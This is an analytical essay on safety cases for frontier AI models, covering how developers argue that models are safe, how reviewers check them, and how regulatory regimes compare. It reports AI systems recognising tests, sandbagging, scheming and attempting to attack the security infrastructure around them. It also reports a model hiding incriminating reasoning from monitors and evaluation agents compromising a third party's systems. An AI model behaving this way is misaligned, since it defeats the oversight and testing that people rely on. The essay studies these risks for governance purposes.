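| Argument | The easiest attack worth worrying about is one in which the model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure. The model scores too low on test tasks to do this, so it is unlikely to enable harder attacks. |
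| Evidence | The model's scores at finding and exploiting software flaws; apprentices' scores on the same tasks; expert opinion on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks; records of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities; plans for detecting new kinds of attack and withdrawing the model. |

A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and extra training on worked examples can greatly raise a model's performance. A hostile government might also train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers do not have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for such gains. They also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

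The model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) examines a naive safety case that ignores this possibility. Suppose a model is as likely to be malicious as harmless, and a malicious one would misbehave at random on 1% of tasks. After about 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the odds that the model is malicious fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a malicious model that recognised every test and behaved well would also pass all 1,000, so the results would not help distinguish it from a harmless one.

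Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but an inability argument for a model like it now has to address that possibility. Further training on correct solutions can bring out hidden abilities, though it may fail if the examples are poor.

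A correct inability argument can become outdated because users build new tools around a model after its release. The margin for improvements in the example is only a forecast. If it proves wrong, the developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it has a strong commercial reason not to. It cannot recall downloaded copies, so the safety case for a downloadable model has to account for improvements much further into the future.

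Eventually a model may be capable enough to cause the harm. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Since a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, an inability argument would already have failed at that point.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with the finding that Astra met the Critical threshold in the company's safety framework, the first model it had placed at that level. A model meets the threshold if it can do either of two things:

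- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after strengthening its safeguards and restricting access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

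### Arguing that a capable model is safe

Once a model can cause the harm, the developer needs another argument. Buhl and colleagues list three: that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it, and that other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause it. They call the last one deference.

OpenAI relied on both safeguards and trustworthiness for Astra. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automated misuse detection, have to catch the remaining 8.5%. To test trustworthiness, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Zero attempts in 100 such tests would still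 be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its announcement contained no estimate of the remaining risk, so a regulator with a numerical limit could not have used it to check whether Astra complied.

The argument from safeguards has the best evidence of the three, because a red team can attack safeguards directly. But *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a failed attack proves little unless the red team was skilled and motivated.

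Evidence of trustworthiness is weaker because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers therefore also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

The argument from deference has the least support. The AI Security Institute considers it unclear whether people can use AI systems to supervise models more capable than themselves. The AI systems doing the checking would also need a safety case. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues accept in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system.

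### Starting the case before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model. In safety engineering, the case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. A case that leaves out this history can become "paper safety", which satisfies reviewers without making the system safer. Feakins and colleagues add that researchers recommend safety cases for AI because other industries use them, and that this reason fails if AI safety cases leave out those industries' methods.

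The criticism applies better to Goemans and colleagues than to Buhl and colleagues. Goemans and colleagues' template concerns the decision to release a model, while Buhl and colleagues recommend drafting the argument during development, using it to choose safeguards, and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these recommendations but consider the discussion of them too brief.

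The paper's own example begins with the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while concealing other aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer must provide evidence of what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

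For the weapons hazard, they trace the model's ability to training data containing relevant knowledge, and assume there is too much of this data to remove it all, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The developer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

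On deceptive behaviour, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model that had merely learned to recognise the tests could produce the same result.

The example is a useful way to organise a case, but it would not convince a sceptical regulator. Feakins and colleagues do not estimate how much risk each measure against weapons removes or say how much may remain. They accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for AI.

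A developer could reply that nobody yet knows how to determine a trained model's behaviour by design. An engineer can choose the wall thickness of a pressure vessel and calculate the pressure at which it will burst, but an AI developer chooses the training data and the behaviour to reward, then has to test the model to find out what it has learned. Training with human feedback and deliberative alignment both work this way, so even a safety case that begins at the design stage depends heavily on tests of the finished model.

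The reply is right that an early case can prove little, but that does not justify starting late, because early decisions still affect the risk. For example, OpenAI says its alignment improvements for Astra ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to how it graded the model during later training.

A model can also do harm before its release. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. A safety case that covers only release would not address that danger. An AI developer could submit a first version of its case before a large training run, just as a nuclear licensee submits a safety report before major construction.

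## Reviewing the safety case and enforcing the goal

A reviewer first checks what the safety case covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the system they are assessing. If they draw it too tightly, their argument misses some of the risks they are responsible for. For example, an AI developer that drew the boundary around its public product would leave out the unreleased models its own staff use.

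The reviewer then tests the logic by asking whether each claim would follow if all the evidence for it were sound. In the earlier cyber-attack example, the test tasks must resemble real attacks for low scores to show that a model cannot help a novice. A reviewer who doubts this resemblance can reject the argument without disputing the scores.

No regulator has time to check all the evidence, so reviewers take samples, trace figures back to the original records and repeat some of the tests. If 5% of the items in a long case are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰), and would need to check 59 for a 95% chance. But sampling cannot reveal a hazard that the developer never listed, because the case contains no evidence about it. To find missing hazards, reviewers need their own list, which they can build from accidents elsewhere and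 from talking to the people who run the system.

Finally, the reviewer accepts the case, refuses it, or accepts it with conditions. For an AI model, the conditions might restrict who can use the model or set an expiry date for the acceptance. Both the reviewer and the company have reason to prefer conditions to a refusal, but conditions protect people only if somebody later checks that the company has met them.

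### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a hot-air duct. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traced the danger to design changes that were decades old.

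The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's project team had left the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and then signed off the work. QinetiQ, the team's independent safety adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

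The Nimrod case displayed several signs of paper safety:

- The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the analysis as a formality.
- The documents looked complete while much of the hazard analysis remained unfinished.
- The independent adviser endorsed work it had not checked.
- The project team cared more about finishing the case than about what was in it.
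- When a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004, nobody used the warning to re-examine the case properly.

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, relying on outside consultants and lacking input from the people who operate the equipment. A reviewer can look for most of these faults without much technical expertise, for instance by counting unresolved hazards or asking operators what the case requires of them.

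### Confirmation bias and doubts about AI safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the task itself is part of the problem, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks safety analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case fits this objection, since its analysts began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. But a regulator still has to decide whether a system may operate, and a list of dangers doesn't settle whether the company has dealt with them well enough. Leveson's method is therefore better for preparing and challenging a safety case than for replacing one.

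Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a different objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He doubts that, if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies could show that it poses little existential risk, because the science would not be ready and companies would be unwilling to stop and wait for it.

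In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) predicts that under these conditions a review would become a stamp of approval. If nobody knows what a convincing case looks like, reviewers must rely on unprincipled judgement while companies press them to let progress continue, and they might favour some companies over others. Westover adds that a company's research is dangerous even if it never releases the resulting model, because spies could steal it. As a stopgap, Westover suggests simple limits, such as a ban on using AI models in AI research until they are six months old.

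The law can require a safety case to cover theft, and a developer can submit the case before training. The prediction that reviewers will give in is harder to answer. A government could impose a fixed delay while reviewers learn their job, and this would be much easier to enforce than a judgement about an argument. But waiting six months does not make a model safe, so somebody would still have to assess the risk afterwards.

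Three remedies would make giving in less likely. First, someone outside the development team can write a counter-argument, which is close to what Leveson wants, and the developer then has to answer it. Second, independent reviewers can check the case, though QinetiQ's example shows that independence does little good if they don't read it. Third, the regulator can publish in advance what it will refuse, so that it cannot quietly relax the standard when an important launch is due.

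### OpenAI reviews its own cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the safety documents that OpenAI thinks a company should be required to have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

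The journalist 卜 summarises the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and it resembles the offshore one at almost every step. The training team explains how it will contain and monitor the model and keep it from learning bad behaviour. A second employee looks for flaws in the argument and makes a separate estimate of the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

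Under the guidelines, an approved run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. A newly discovered security flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. Auditors must have enough access to check the case, and OpenAI considers safety when it judges the performance of the leaders responsible. At the time, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice.

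OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's practice at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls make the promise to stop more credible. An offshore operator can shut a well, but an AI developer without such a system might struggle to halt thousands of running agents.

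OpenAI sets the goal, writes and approves the safety case, and decides what happens to anyone who breaks the rules. The main check on the executives is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee can require the company to reduce risks. However, the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

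Internal dissent also depends on staff feeling free to disagree. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and, according to the Associated Press, denied dismissing them over their safety concerns. Whoever is right, an employee writing a dissenting report might now be more cautious.

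### What the outside assessors can do

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, reports that the company admitted staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower assessment, in which its staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to some safety case documents and at least one unreleased model.

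OpenAI approves which Transluce employees may take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment, can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the Safety and Security Committee an uncensored version. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which prevent OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

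NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. It also falls short of the standard in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argued in September that assessors need the same access as an employee because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access may stop Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

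OpenAI's assessors can still find errors that the company has missed, and their reports may embarrass it into correcting them. But they cannot refuse a safety case, and they have only what OpenAI agreed to give them, whereas a British safety inspector has a legal right to enter a workplace and demand documents.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in a commentary with the same title. There should be "evolving limits" on how much smarter superintelligence becomes than people, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The proposal refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

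Downes is too dismissive of the second principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case regime does. But a company's proposal does not bind its competitors. And a perplexity score measures ability, so someone would still have to decide which scores are dangerous and which safeguards are sufficient.

### Laws and bills compared with the offshore regime

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admits on OpenAI's behalf that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and calls for mandatory federal requirements. Two sets of public rules already apply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has had power since August 2026 to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on these developers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is a way to comply with those duties.

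Two American proposals would go further than the state rules or replace them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, in July. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. Anthropic's proposal is a leaked discussion draft that Politico published in October.

| Regime | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Who judges the developer's argument | Must the developer wait for outside approval? | Who can punish or stop it |
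|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore law | Parliament, through ALARP | HSE | Yes | HSE and the courts |
| OpenAI's guidelines | OpenAI | Senior OpenAI staff | No | OpenAI |
| SB 53 | The developer | No official reviewer | No | California's attorney general, through the courts |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | The Commission's AI Office | No | The Commission |
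| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress, through a test of benefits against risks | Licensed private assessors | No | The federal government and participating states |
| Anthropic's draft | No official standard | Evaluators who certify themselves | No | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore comply even if its framework is weak. The law still makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

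The EU code comes closer to a safety case. A signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, then gives the AI Office a report explaining why its model meets that level and what could make the explanation fail. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. But the developer can release the model before the AI Office accepts the report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the European and Californian rules in one document, applies to released models and, only in some cases, to internal ones.

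The FRONTIER Act would add a review of whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. All developers above a lower size threshold would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge their safeguards. The assessor would examine both internal and released models and report to the government at least every six months. The bill also allows emergency suspension.

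The bill's weakest part is its goal. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. ALARP is stricter, because it requires a company to keep reducing a risk even when the benefits outweigh it. A developer that expects its model to cure major diseases could use the bill's test to justify a very large risk. The bill also leaves private assessors to weigh those benefits against possible deaths, which is a political decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes instead that government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

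Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case that it was dangerous. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. If the evidence were inconclusive, as it often is for these risks, the developer could go ahead. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI.

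A reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official with the power to refuse a model could use that power against a political opponent. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a capricious administration. But a law could require developers to show safety first and still let them appeal to a court after a refusal. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and containment failures. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the language overriding state laws.

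### Finding competent and independent reviewers

A regulator needs people who could have written the safety case themselves, and AI companies can pay those people far more than a government normally does. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but well below what leading developers offer. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private assessors, which can pay their staff more than the government can. The government would still need enough experts to judge which assessors are competent, and the bill would let it consult expert panels about the assessors' licences.

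Private assessors have their own conflict of interest because the developer chooses and pays them. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that, under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act counters this by requiring assessors to show they are independent of the industry. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. A regulator could further reduce this conflict of interest by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

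Reviewers must also work quickly. HSE had two and a half years to review the first offshore safety cases, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A reviewer who first saw the case at that announcement would have had little time to repeat the tests. If officials worked permanently inside the company and reviewed the argument in stages, starting before training, they would have less to do at the end. Setting up a review system would also take time. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write the licensing rules and then up to a year from the first licence before existing developers must hire an assessor, so the first assessments might not begin until 18 months after it became law.

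Officials who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook, and a government department may have its own reasons to want the industry to grow. After Piper Alpha, Cullen's report led the government to move offshore safety out of the department that also licensed oil production, even though Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production first. AI governance mostly lacks this separation. The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The EU's AI Office must support innovation as well as enforce the law, and Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the department that promotes the country's AI industry. A separate safety agency would cost more and might struggle to recruit, but its head would not also be responsible for the growth of the companies it regulates.
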